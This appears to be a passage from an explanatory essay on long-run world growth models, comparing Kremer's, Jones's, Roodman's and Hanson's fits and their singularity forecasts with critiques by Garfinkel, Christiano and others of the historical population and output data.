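Because the factors multiply, their contributions should be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the 108-fold rise in population accounts for about 40% of the increase and the 245-fold rise in the inventors' share for 47%. From 1500 to 1900 the two factors are nearly equal, at 38 and 39. The inventors' share contributes clearly more only in the 20th century.

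The results of Jones's simulation count against the claim that total population was the main limit on progress throughout history, but they support a population bottleneck if that means the number of people able to do research rather than the number alive. Paying inventors a larger share of output speeds up progress in the model by drawing more workers into research, so the factors of 108 and 245 both come from having more people looking for ideas, and only the factor of 4 has another source.

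However, Jones had no data on what past societies paid their inventors, so the factor of 245 reflects whatever was needed to match the population estimates, not just property rights. Better schools, printing or more contact between regions would all contribute to it. Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. They imply that no new ideas appeared from 500 BCE to 600 CE or in the 17th century, when Galileo and Newton were working. Population grew so slowly in those periods that the model can match it only if invention stops and productivity falls.

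The split also depends on λ. If the total increase and the factor for earlier knowledge stay fixed, population and the remaining influences divide the increase as follows for different values of λ. The lowest value, 0.66, comes from Kremer's method with Roodman's estimate of B.

| λ | Factor from population | Factor from earlier knowledge | Factor from the inventors' share and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
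| 0.66 | about 60 | 4 | about 430 |
| 0.75 (Jones) | 108 | 4 | 245 |
| 1 | about 510 | 4 | about 50 |

With λ at 1, population becomes by far the largest factor. Jones set λ to 3/4 because it fits estimates of society's returns from research, but he calls the choice difficult. He is less concerned about φ. Values near 1 would imply that people in 5000 BCE devoted as much as 5% of output to invention, which he finds implausible, and lower values make little difference to his account of the past. He also assumes that inventors' share of output was 5% in the 20th century, but this mainly sets the level of the share and has little effect on how much it rose.

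Two further simulations of Jones's model change the share of output that inventors receive. In the first, the share is 0.5% throughout history. Income still stays low for thousands of years and then rises sharply around the time of the Industrial Revolution, although population is too high along the way. In the second, the share follows its fitted path until 1900 and then stays at its 19th-century level of 0.4%. The take-off still happens, but more than 300 years later. The loop between people and ideas is therefore enough to produce an industrial revolution in the model, but changes in the inventors' share strongly affect when it happens.

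### Why China did not industrialise first

In Kremer's figures, China had about 225 million people in 1750 and Europe had 140 million. If population drives invention, China might seem the more likely place for an industrial revolution.

Kremer replies, as he does for Belgium and Zaire, that China and Europe could share inventions, even if this took centuries, so his model doesn't predict which of them would lead. He also argues that inventiveness depends on income and institutions as well as population. Differences in these can outweigh population over a few centuries or between countries, but he expects them to average out over ten thousand years.

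Low income probably can't explain much of why a much larger population did less research. Once his model includes capital, a larger population reduces total research only if inventiveness rises faster than about the seventh power of income, rather than the cube. Institutions and culture would therefore have to explain most of the difference.

The replies reconcile the model with the Chinese example, but they also reduce the evidence for it. If we discount China's failure to lead, we can't cite Europe's success as support, which leaves only isolated regions for a fair comparison. The replies also mean that population is a poor guide to what will happen in one country over one century.

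Klasen and Nestmann (2004), in *Population, Population Density, and Technological Change*, add population density to Kremer's model and argue that this better explains the link between population and development. People who live close together may exchange ideas more easily. But parts of China were also very densely populated, so density doesn't obviously answer the objection. Birchenall suggests that success with an old technology can delay the move to a new one. Europe, for example, was where industry began, but it had not invented farming independently.

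### Institutions, education and culture

The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the effect of plagues on wages. They found no growth until about 1600, modest growth for the next two centuries and faster growth after about 1810. Growth therefore began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the crown. Some economists and historians argue that growth began when institutions allowed inventors to profit from their work, and for England they often point to that revolution. Other institutions may have improved earlier, however.

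The long period without growth is a smaller problem for Kremer than it first appears. In his data, world population rose from 360 million in 1300 to 545 million in 1600. With γ at 1/3, this requires only about a 15% improvement in technology, and a single country could easily have gone without a gain that small. The English estimates are harder to reconcile with Jones's fit, which has no new ideas anywhere in the world in the century when English productivity began to grow.

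The economists Oded Galor and David Weil developed unified growth theory to explain Malthusian stagnation and modern growth with a single model. A larger population at first produces slightly faster technological progress, much as in Kremer's model. Once technology changes quickly enough, schooling becomes more valuable, because educated people can adapt to new methods. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Educated people invent more, which makes schooling more valuable still.

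As Jones notes, this process makes something like an industrial revolution inevitable from the start. The theory is consistent with Kremer's view that population size mattered in the distant past, but it attributes much more of recent progress to education. The two accounts are hard to tell apart using world data, because population, schooling and technology all rose together after 1800.

The historian Joel Mokyr gives more weight to culture. He argues that in the 17th and 18th centuries, educated Europeans came to believe that studying nature could improve daily life, and shared their findings across borders. This could explain why Europe led a more populous China, but beliefs are harder to measure than populations. Population size still matters alongside culture and schooling. If these raise the number of ideas each person finds, they have a greater effect in a larger population, and the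 factor of 245 in Jones's simulation would include them.

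## Fitting the model to 12,000 years of world output

Comparing separate societies can suggest that larger populations innovated faster, but it can't show how strongly growth responds to size. The scale exponent B measures that response, and estimating it requires a long record of growth. Kremer estimated B from world population. Roodman estimated it from world output, which he considers a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. His paper dates from June 2020 and uses data ending in 2019, though he posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

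### Building the output series

Nobody recorded world output in the distant past, so Roodman multiplies estimated population by estimated average income. His population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which Kremer also used. His later figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison and then the United Nations. Maddison also supplies income per person for the years 1 and 1000, and from 1500 onwards. All amounts are in 1990 dollars.

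For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes that people lived at subsistence, which Maddison put at $400 per person a year. Multiplying this by a population of four million gives an annual world output of $1.6 billion.

Population estimates exist for the years between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, but income estimates do not. Roodman fills the gap by assuming that the two rose together on a logarithmic scale. Over that period population grew from 4 million to 168 million, and income from $400 to $467. The population in 1000 BCE, 50 million, is about two-thirds of the way up that scale, so he also puts income two-thirds of the way up, at $444. He fills the gaps between 1 and 1500 CE in the same way.

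| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | Output (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 | $22 |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

This method can give wrong results over short periods. World population fell slightly between 1300 and 1400, so income in the series falls too, from $551 to $541, but Roodman points out that European incomes probably rose after the Black Death.

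Such errors have little effect on the long-run pattern because income changed so little before 1700. Population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, while income rose by only about 60%, so the early part of the output series mostly reflects population. Since 1700, population and income have contributed about equally to output growth, rising 13-fold and 15-fold.

Roodman gives uncertain estimates less weight. He takes his margins of error from HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers use. They run from 100% in 10,000 BCE to 75% in the year 1, 25% in 1700 and 1% from 2000. If h is the margin written as a fraction, the weight is

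weight = 1 / (1 + 2h²)

An estimate for 10,000 BCE has a weight of one-third, compared with 0.47 for the year 1 and 0.89 for 1700. These weights limit the influence of any single ancient figure, but they can't correct a mistake that affects all of them.

The economist Brad DeLong published an output series in 1998. To estimate ancient incomes, he used the relationship between income and population growth from the early 19th century to about the Second World War. He also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000, because standard measures miss much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods. Roodman makes neither adjustment. He doubts that a relationship observed as Malthusian conditions were ending applies to the millennia when those conditions held, and he notes that goods also improved before 1800.

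### Kremer's regression

Kremer divided a million years of population history into 37 periods, the last of them the 1980s. For each period he compared the average growth rate with the population at the start:

growth rate = constant + K × (population)^B

If the pace of technological progress hadn't depended on population, the starting population wouldn't help predict growth. Kremer first set B to 1 and found that each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. The constant was close to zero, as his simple model predicts. Three other sets of population estimates gave increases of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

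He then estimated B, giving more weight to longer periods because the effects of wars and epidemics tend to average out over time. Using all 37 periods, the estimate was 1.03, with a standard error (how much an estimate might vary by chance) of 0.08. Leaving out the 1970s and 1980s, when falling birth rates may already have affected growth, raised the estimate to 1.22.

The estimate of B depends a good deal on how the periods are weighted. When Kremer gave every period the same weight, leaving out the last two now lowered B from 1.43 to 0.91. He warned readers to take the estimates "with a grain of salt", since a wide range of values fitted the data almost equally well. The estimates are consistent with hyperbolic growth but can't establish it precisely.

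When Kremer cut the record off at earlier dates, the weighted relationship between population and growth was statistically significant for every end date after 4000 BCE, so the Industrial Revolution alone doesn't explain it. Random errors in the population figures probably make the relationship look weaker than it was. If historians underestimate the population in one year, growth over the next period looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow faster than they did.

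### Letting shocks affect later growth

Kremer's regression adds one random error to each period's growth. This poorly describes a period as long as 5,000 years, because it ignores how a shock affects later growth within the period. If a plague killed a tenth of humanity in 9500 BCE, for example, fewer people would be left to invent things in the following centuries, so technology would improve more slowly and population would fall further behind the path it would otherwise have taken. Kremer acknowledged in his footnotes that shocks carry over into later growth and that modelling them explicitly would be more complicated.

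Roodman builds such a model. In simplified form, it is

growth rate = s × (output)^B + δ + random shock

Here δ (delta) is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the loss from forgotten techniques. Shocks arrive continuously, and each one changes the level of output, which determines how fast the economy tends to grow. Roodman uses stochastic calculus, which financial economists use to price options, to calculate the probability of each level of output at any later date. This method treats gaps of five years and five thousand years consistently, whereas applying Kremer's five-year equation twice gives a different result from applying it once to ten years.

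This matters for dating a take-off because early shocks move the date much more than late ones. If B is 0.55, losing a tenth of output 10,000 years before the singularity delays it by about 600 years. The same loss 100 years before the singularity delays it by about 6 years. Under exponential growth, losing a tenth of output would cause the same delay whenever it happened.

The effect shows clearly in 20 histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BCE. They all started with the same output and followed the same equation, but one took off by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE.

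Roodman also tested the two methods on artificial histories that he generated from his own model with B set at 0.55. Both gave about the right answer on average, but estimates from Kremer's method were nearly three times as widely spread. Using Roodman's model to generate the histories favours his method, so the test shows only that his method is more precise if the model is correct.

### The preferred estimate

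Roodman's preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one figure per decade after 1950, plus 2019. It gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An economy ten times as large therefore grows about 3.5 times as fast. Exponential growth would require a B of zero, which is 11 standard errors away.

A simpler analysis, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, gives a similar figure. It uses DeLong's output series without the adjustment for quality, and its estimates correspond to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

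Roodman also uses B to estimate φ, the effect of existing technology on further discovery, in a version of his model without fixed resources. He gets 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. This is close to zero and far above his figure of −3.0 from modern American data. Both estimates could be right if ideas have become harder to find only in recent decades. But the long-run estimate also varies from −0.31 to 0.47, depending on which version of the series he uses.

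Roodman then starts the fitted model from actual output in 2019. Half of the possible paths reach the singularity by 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median date is 2031 to 2063. The chance of never reaching the singularity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹ in the fitted model, although Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make it possible rather than inevitable.

### How the choice of data changes the date

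Roodman repeated the calculation with other versions of the data. The table gives the main results.

| Data | B | Median date of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
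| Preferred series, with older output figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series, with older output figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |

The ancient figures have little effect on the date. Roodman tried both dividing and multiplying the estimate for 10,000 BCE by 2.7, with smaller changes to later, more reliable figures, and the date moved by only three or four years. The model starts from output in 2019, so the distant past affects the date only through the fitted parameters.

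The postwar data matter more. Roodman worries that yearly figures mix booms and recessions into the long-run trend. Output is unusually high at the end of a boom and then tends to grow slowly, which could lower B by making it look as if large economies grow more slowly. This is a reasonable argument for using one figure per decade, though he only mildly prefers that version. With yearly figures the date is 2073, ten years after the end of the preferred version's confidence range.

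The two series that stop in 2000 show what the method would have predicted at the time. Roodman's own series gave 2031, so 19 more years of data delayed the predicted date by 16 years. DeLong's series gave 2022, which has already passed. AI Impacts found similar instability over longer periods. Growth between about the years 0 and 500 pointed to a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 pointed to about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 pointed to the late 20th century.

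Fitting the model to population gives a much later date than fitting it to output, even though B is almost the same, because the population data include the worldwide fall in birth rates. The date is also much less certain, with a standard error of 48 years. The B of 0.56 is about half of Kremer's 1.03. Some of the difference probably comes from the change of method, and some from Roodman's data, which include the decades of slowing population growth after Kremer's data end in 1990.

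The model fits income per person badly. Income barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly, which gives a B of 1.70. With B that high, the typical simulated history takes off by about 6800 BCE. The good fit to total output therefore depends heavily on population, which accounts for most of the growth before 1700.

### Why the million-year fit makes take-off unlikely

When the series starts in 1 million BCE instead, with yearly data after 1950, the fitted model implies a 97.8% chance that humanity would never take off. Only one of 99 simulated histories took off.

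Output may never take off in this version of the model because it starts so low. Roodman assumes 125,000 people at $400 each, or $50 million. At that size, the growth term in the equation adds about 0.003% a year, but the constant loss δ removes about 0.004%. Output tends to shrink unless good luck raises it above about $77 million, where the two balance. In the preferred version, which starts with $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, the chance of never taking off is practically zero.

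Roodman suggests two interpretations. Humanity may have been very lucky, which is less odd than it looks because only people in a history where growth took off could do the calculation. Or the model may leave out something important, and he is certain that it does. It has a single variable, so it can't represent how population and income held each other steady under Malthusian conditions. It also applies the same parameters before and after the evolution of language, although language greatly changed how ideas spread.

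The second interpretation seems more useful. The 97.8% reflects what happens when one equation has to fit both a million years of near-stagnation and two centuries of rapid growth, and it is weak evidence about how lucky our ancestors were.

### Where the preferred fit fails

Since 10,000 BCE, actual output has stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Roodman fitted the model to the same data, which makes the close match less impressive. Predicting each figure using only earlier ones is a harder test.

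Roodman fits the model to data up to 1700 and simulates growth to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He then adds the 1820 figure to the data and predicts 1870, and so on. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model now had data from the early Industrial Revolution. From 1990 onwards, all four figures were low relative to the simulations.

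If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one would not help to predict the next. Roodman finds that the percentiles from the version fitted to all the data pass the test for even spread, though he notes that this may only be because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. They fail the test for independence, since a pattern this strong would appear less than 1% of the time if they were independent. With yearly data after 1950, the model fails both tests.

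The fitted equation also gives a growth rate for any level of output, so its figures can be set beside what happened.

| Period | Growth rate from the equation at the start of the period | Actual average growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
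| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

In the 1960s the world economy grew more than twice as fast as the equation implies. Since the 1980s it has grown more slowly than implied, and in the 2010s it grew at only about 60% of the implied rate. The recent shortfall is somewhat larger than the table shows, because the implied growth rate would have kept rising during each period.

Output became nearly nine times as large between 1960 and 2019. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled, but it fell from about 5% a year to under 4%. Kremer's population data show a similar slowdown after 1970.

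These errors come in long runs, first too low and then too high, so they don't look random and independent. A smooth curve can pass close to most of the points over 12,000 years and still miss the sudden acceleration of the 19th century and the slowdown since the 1960s, the two changes that matter most for a forecast.

### Checking the forecast against growth since 2019

In his non-technical account, Roodman fits a simple curve without random shocks and extends it towards 2047. On this curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its level in 2007. To reach that from $73.6 trillion in 2019, output would have to grow by about 11% a year for 18 years. World output grew by roughly 3% a year between 2019 and 2025, including the fall in 2020 and the rebound in 2021.

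Comparing 3% with 11% is a little unfair, because growth on the curve starts below 11% and speeds up. Between 2019 and 2025 the curve rises by about 7.5% a year, still more than twice the actual rate. It reaches about $122 trillion by 2025, while growth of 3% a year gives about $88 trillion. Getting from $88 trillion to $500 trillion by 2037 would take growth of nearly 16% a year.

This shortfall alone doesn't refute the model with random shocks, because the fitted shocks are large. At the 2019 level of output, a typical shock over one year is about 10% of output in either direction. Actual output in 2025 would therefore fall in roughly the lowest fifth of the model's predictions.

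The model's random shocks are much too large for the modern economy, in which yearly growth ranged only from about −1% to 7% between 1950 and 2019 in Roodman's series. Roodman had to assume a particular relationship between output and the size of shocks to keep the equations solvable, and he concedes that this may misstate how random history was. Large shocks also make the forecast hard to test over a few years, because almost any modest growth rate can be explained as bad luck. Growth that has stayed below the forecast for several decades is stronger evidence against the model.

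### What the error range leaves out

The range of 16 years either side of 2047 measures how far the median date might move because the model's parameters are estimated imprecisely. It seems narrow for a model of 12,000 years of history, but Roodman calculates it by assuming that the equation is correct and will continue to apply. He states that his simulations do not include uncertainty about the model's structure.

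For example, someone could measure a child's height every year from age 4 to age 12, fit a straight line and calculate quite precisely when the child would be three metres tall. More careful measurements would narrow the range around that date without revealing that children stop growing.

The range is also narrow because the fitted model predicts that the singularity is so close. The standard error is 8 years when the model starts from 2019, but more than 3,000 years when it starts from 10,000 BCE, which gives a median date of 1527. Most of the precision from the 2019 start comes from how fast output is already growing in the model, which leaves little time for differences to build up.

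That claim is wrong for 2019. The fitted equation gives a growth rate of about 7% a year at that year's output, but growth averaged 3.6% over the previous nine years. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3.6%, the formula behind Solow's 200 years puts the singularity about 50 years away, at around 2070, instead of 28 years away. Correcting the starting growth rate alone moves the date outside the range, even if growth starts accelerating again with the same B.

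## Checking whether growth rose smoothly or in separate jumps

Roodman's fitted curve is too low for the 19th century and too high for recent decades. A smooth curve would make these errors if growth had moved in jumps, staying at one rate for thousands of years and then shifting to a much higher one. Each jump might have had its own cause, and population might have had little to do with any of them.

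In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) compares two accounts of long-run growth. In Kremer's, growth has tended to accelerate ever since people began to farm, and the Industrial Revolution continued the trend. In the other, growth jumped to a higher rate with farming and again with industry, without steady acceleration in between. Garfinkel leans towards jumps but thinks the evidence is too poor to settle the matter. Christiano and Roodman both replied at length in the comments on his post.

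### What the record before 1700 can show

Everyone in this debate agrees that growth is much faster now than in 1700, so a regression that includes the modern period will give a positive B whichever account is right. Garfinkel imagines a population that stays level until 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. Its size never affects its growth rate, but B is still well above zero because the fast growth and the large populations occur in the same years. Distinguishing the two accounts therefore requires data from before the modern period.

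He fitted Kremer's equation to world population from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding later estimates one at a time. The estimate of B was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range allows either exponential growth or some acceleration, but rules out the B of 1 in Kremer's simple model.

Kremer gave longer periods more weight and found a significant relationship for every end date after 4000 BCE. With similar weights, Garfinkel also gets a B above zero for most end dates, but mainly because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that period, B isn't significant until about the Industrial Revolution. Population grew very slowly in those five thousand years, when farming was only beginning, so a single jump in growth as farming spread would give the same result. Kremer's series goes back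 a million years and contains even more slow growth from before farming.

Christiano prefers to compare growth over two long periods because short ones are noisy. In Roodman's figures, population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. The apparent acceleration depends on the estimate for the year 1. If the population that year was 252 million rather than 168 million, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin that Roodman uses for that year. Christiano provisionally accepts that the figures from 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to support his view that growth rose smoothly, though he doesn't think they support jumps either.

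### Where the early population figures come from

The population figure for the year 1 comes from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which Kremer and Roodman both used. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, but give population figures back to 400 BCE. They assign Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. In their estimates, the population exactly doubled between the year 1 and the year 1000 in 35% of the 82 countries with figures for both years.

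Rounding adds further errors. In the atlas, Portugal's population grew by 39% in the 15th century, but after allowing for rounding, the true increase could be from 19% to 58%. The atlas can also be wrong about well-documented countries. It shows the population of England and Wales growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, but historians who worked backwards from a census, using records of births and deaths, found that the population shrank slightly.

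McEvedy and Jones also let their view of growth influence their figures. They defended their estimate for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" they thought described human population. The demographers Caldwell and Schindlmayr, whom Guinnane cites, call this "a dangerous circularity". The acceleration before 1500 depends on this estimate.

To see how this affects a test, suppose a historian has good evidence for only two dates, with 5 million people at the first and 160 million 5,000 years later. The population has doubled five times, and the historian has to decide when each doubling happened.

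| Assumption used to fill the gap | Years taken by each doubling | B that a regression then finds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 2,581, 1,290, 645, 323, 161 | 1 |

Either way, the regression fits perfectly and returns the historian's assumption. Filling in more dates would make the estimate look more precise without adding evidence. The atlas mixes evidence with assumptions like these, and readers often can't tell which is which.

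If McEvedy and Jones assumed steady growth, their figures would hide any acceleration. Garfinkel finds that an exponential curve fits better than a hyperbolic one from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, but this may only reflect that assumption. He draws no firm conclusion from it because he regards many of the figures as close to "armchair guesses".

Using output instead of population doesn't avoid the problem either, because Maddison, who supplied much of Roodman's series, took many of his early population figures from the atlas. According to Guinnane, he changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. McEvedy and Jones based some of their population figures on their view of a region's economy, so estimates of economic growth that use those figures partly reflect their opinions about that economy.

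### Signs of farming in radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without the atlas. They radiocarbon-date human remains, charcoal and other deposits, count how many come from each period, and correct for older material being more likely to have disappeared. If larger populations leave more behind, the corrected counts should roughly follow the number of people.

Garfinkel gathered studies of this kind for several regions, including China. Most show population growing rapidly over a short period, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions population then levelled off or fell. Average growth over the few thousand years around each spurt was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If growth sped up as population rose, it should have been slower in those earlier periods, when there were fewer people.

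Roodman calls the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's work. But Garfinkel took the growth rates from published graphs and summary figures and did no statistical analysis. Christiano distrusts using radiocarbon evidence to estimate population, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. For example, a village that starts burning more wood could look like one with more people. He adds that accelerating growth with random shocks would also produce spurts, and that it is easy to find an event to explain a spurt afterwards. Garfinkel admits he doesn't know whether researchers date "intensive farming" independently of the population growth it supposedly caused. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for telling whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps.

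Even if the spurts are real, they don't show that world population jumped. People took up farming at different times in different regions, so many sudden local increases could add up to a fairly smooth rise in the world total.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson has the most developed model of growth in jumps. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) models two million years of world output as a few modes of growth, each with a constant doubling time. A faster mode starts out too small to notice and eventually overtakes the slower one. Suppose a new sector is a millionth the size of the rest of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while the rest doubles every 900. The new sector catches up after about 300 years, and for most of that time it has almost no effect on total growth.

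In the simplest version, total output is the sum of the modes. Hanson prefers one that can also make a transition sharper or more gradual:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the older and newer modes. When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. Hanson's revision of May 2000 gives these estimates:

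| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Doublings of output so far | a for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE | 8.9 | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, which Hanson attributes to competition for land and labour. The transition to industry has been much slower because industry and farming helped each other.

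The preferred version of Hanson's model differs from the data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. A better test is to fit the model to data up to 1900 and forecast the 20th century. The simple sum of four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the 37-fold increase in the data. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold increase.

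The preferred version also fits the data poorly after 2000. In that version, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so growth should be about 5.5% a year, halfway between their two rates, and still rising. Actual growth since 2019 has been about 3%. Part of the gap may come from Hanson's data, since DeLong's allowance for better goods adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth between 1800 and 2000. But that is too little to explain the whole gap, so Hanson's model has much the same problem with the recent slowdown as Roodman's.

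To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes it will be faster than industry by about the same factor as each earlier mode was faster than the one before it. He counts the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. This gives him three past speedups, each of roughly 150 to 250 times, and a predicted doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. If that mode became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

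Those figures depend heavily on the version of the model. The simple sum of four modes gives a next doubling time from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's preferred version puts the next transition in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on how long he assumes a mode lasts. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he still expects a new mode within a century or so, with the economy doubling every month or faster.

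Three increases in speed are very few to extrapolate from, and one of them is measured by comparing brain size with economic output. The earliest population figures, about ten thousand people two million years ago, come from genetic evidence. One commenter on Garfinkel's post points out that genetic diversity is a poor guide to total numbers, because it can fall when one tribe wipes out another even if the total population is growing.

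### Whether one equation can cover ten thousand years

Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, even though any B above 0 points to a singularity. The top of Garfinkel's range, 0.5, is close to Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel accepts this criticism. He started with B equal to 1 and only partly revised his document.

Roodman also asks what would count as a good fit, since any curve fits the record if the errors can take any form. A modeller therefore has to specify what random errors should look like. The usual assumption is that they are independent, so long runs of errors in the same direction count against the model. Neither Garfinkel nor Hanson specifies errors in this way. Garfinkel later proposed a standard, that B for the period from 5000 BCE to 1700 should not be significantly below 0.5, but he doubts that refined statistics can make up for such poor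 data. Roodman's own model fails the test of independence, and he concedes that accelerations may have come in episodes, perhaps all of them in the past.

Roodman points out that growth in jumps can also lead to a singularity. Suppose each mode lasts ten doublings and the next is 150 times as fast. The industrial mode, in which output doubles every 6.3 years, would last 63 years, the next about five months and the one after about a day. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 64 years. In Hanson's table, the growth rate doubles nearly as many times from one mode to the next as output doubles within the earlier mode. Averaged over the jumps, this is like a B of about 0.9, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

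Roodman criticizes Hanson's model for not explaining why a new growth mode begins. Taken literally, the model's sum of exponentials implies that industry already existed two million years ago but was too small to see. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The chance of discovering one may also be proportional to the size of the economy. In that case, a larger economy would still speed up progress, but in steps. Garfinkel points to models in which industry overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) explains a sudden Industrial Revolution by a single process, in which people combine or modify existing goods to make new ones. A sudden rise in growth therefore doesn't prove that its underlying cause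 changed.

Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it is simpler. Each additional growth mode needs its own growth rate and starting size, and a model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even if it is wrong. He also argues that growth after 1500 rose over several centuries rather than in one step. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists world output as doubling over the 600 years to 1570, the 200 years to 1765, the 100 years to 1860 and the 40 years to 1900. Garfinkel replies that a jump may take a few centuries to complete. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised population after 1500, which he regards as something of a fluke.

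Christiano also argues from individual industries. Computer chips, batteries and farming have improved fairly continuously for decades, as people use a technology, copy one another and make small changes. He expects the whole economy to work the same way. Another commenter says many industries improve quickly and then level off. The economic historian Anton Howes likewise argues that the gains from any single improvement eventually run out, as they do for tractors once every farm has one. Growth looks steady only when new improvements arrive often enough.

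Howes adds that an improvement in one industry affects total output in proportion to that industry's size. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed the total, because most output came from farms. Continuous progress in one industry could therefore look like a jump in total output once that industry became large. Christiano accepts that farming may have caused a real jump in this way, when the food people grew overtook the food they found. He thinks nobody has an equally convincing reason for a jump with industry.

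Garfinkel doubts that one variable and a few constants can describe economies as different as foraging, farming and industrial ones. Among foragers, population may have depended mostly on climate and human evolution. Farmers increased output by clearing land, breeding better crops and keeping more draft animals, and nearly all their energy came from plants. Industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research. He also notes that South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history, so institutions can hold growth back whatever the population's size.

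Garfinkel takes Kremer's theory to an extreme, which he admits is unfair. If φ is a little below 1, existing technology slows further percentage growth. The theory then implies that a world of hunter-gatherers with today's population should soon innovate faster than we do. Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that these may also improve faster when more societies try different arrangements. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate the way ideas do.

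Garfinkel argues most convincingly that the early record should not be treated as confirmation of Kremer's equation. He has less evidence that growth rose in jumps instead, and he considers noisy acceleration and jumps about equally plausible. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" when he considers whether history suggests that growth will soon accelerate.

### What the case for AI needs from the past

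Holden Karnofsky, one of Roodman's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, considers what would follow if better data ruled out smooth acceleration. His best guess, in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, is that the existing data fit acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously.

Roodman's projection of a singularity around 2047 depends on growth having risen smoothly in the past. If growth rose in separate jumps, there is no single curve to extend. In that case, Karnofsky would use Hanson's projection, which also has very rapid growth arriving within about a century, though he concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps could justify a better-than-even chance of at least one more, but this doesn't show when it would happen.

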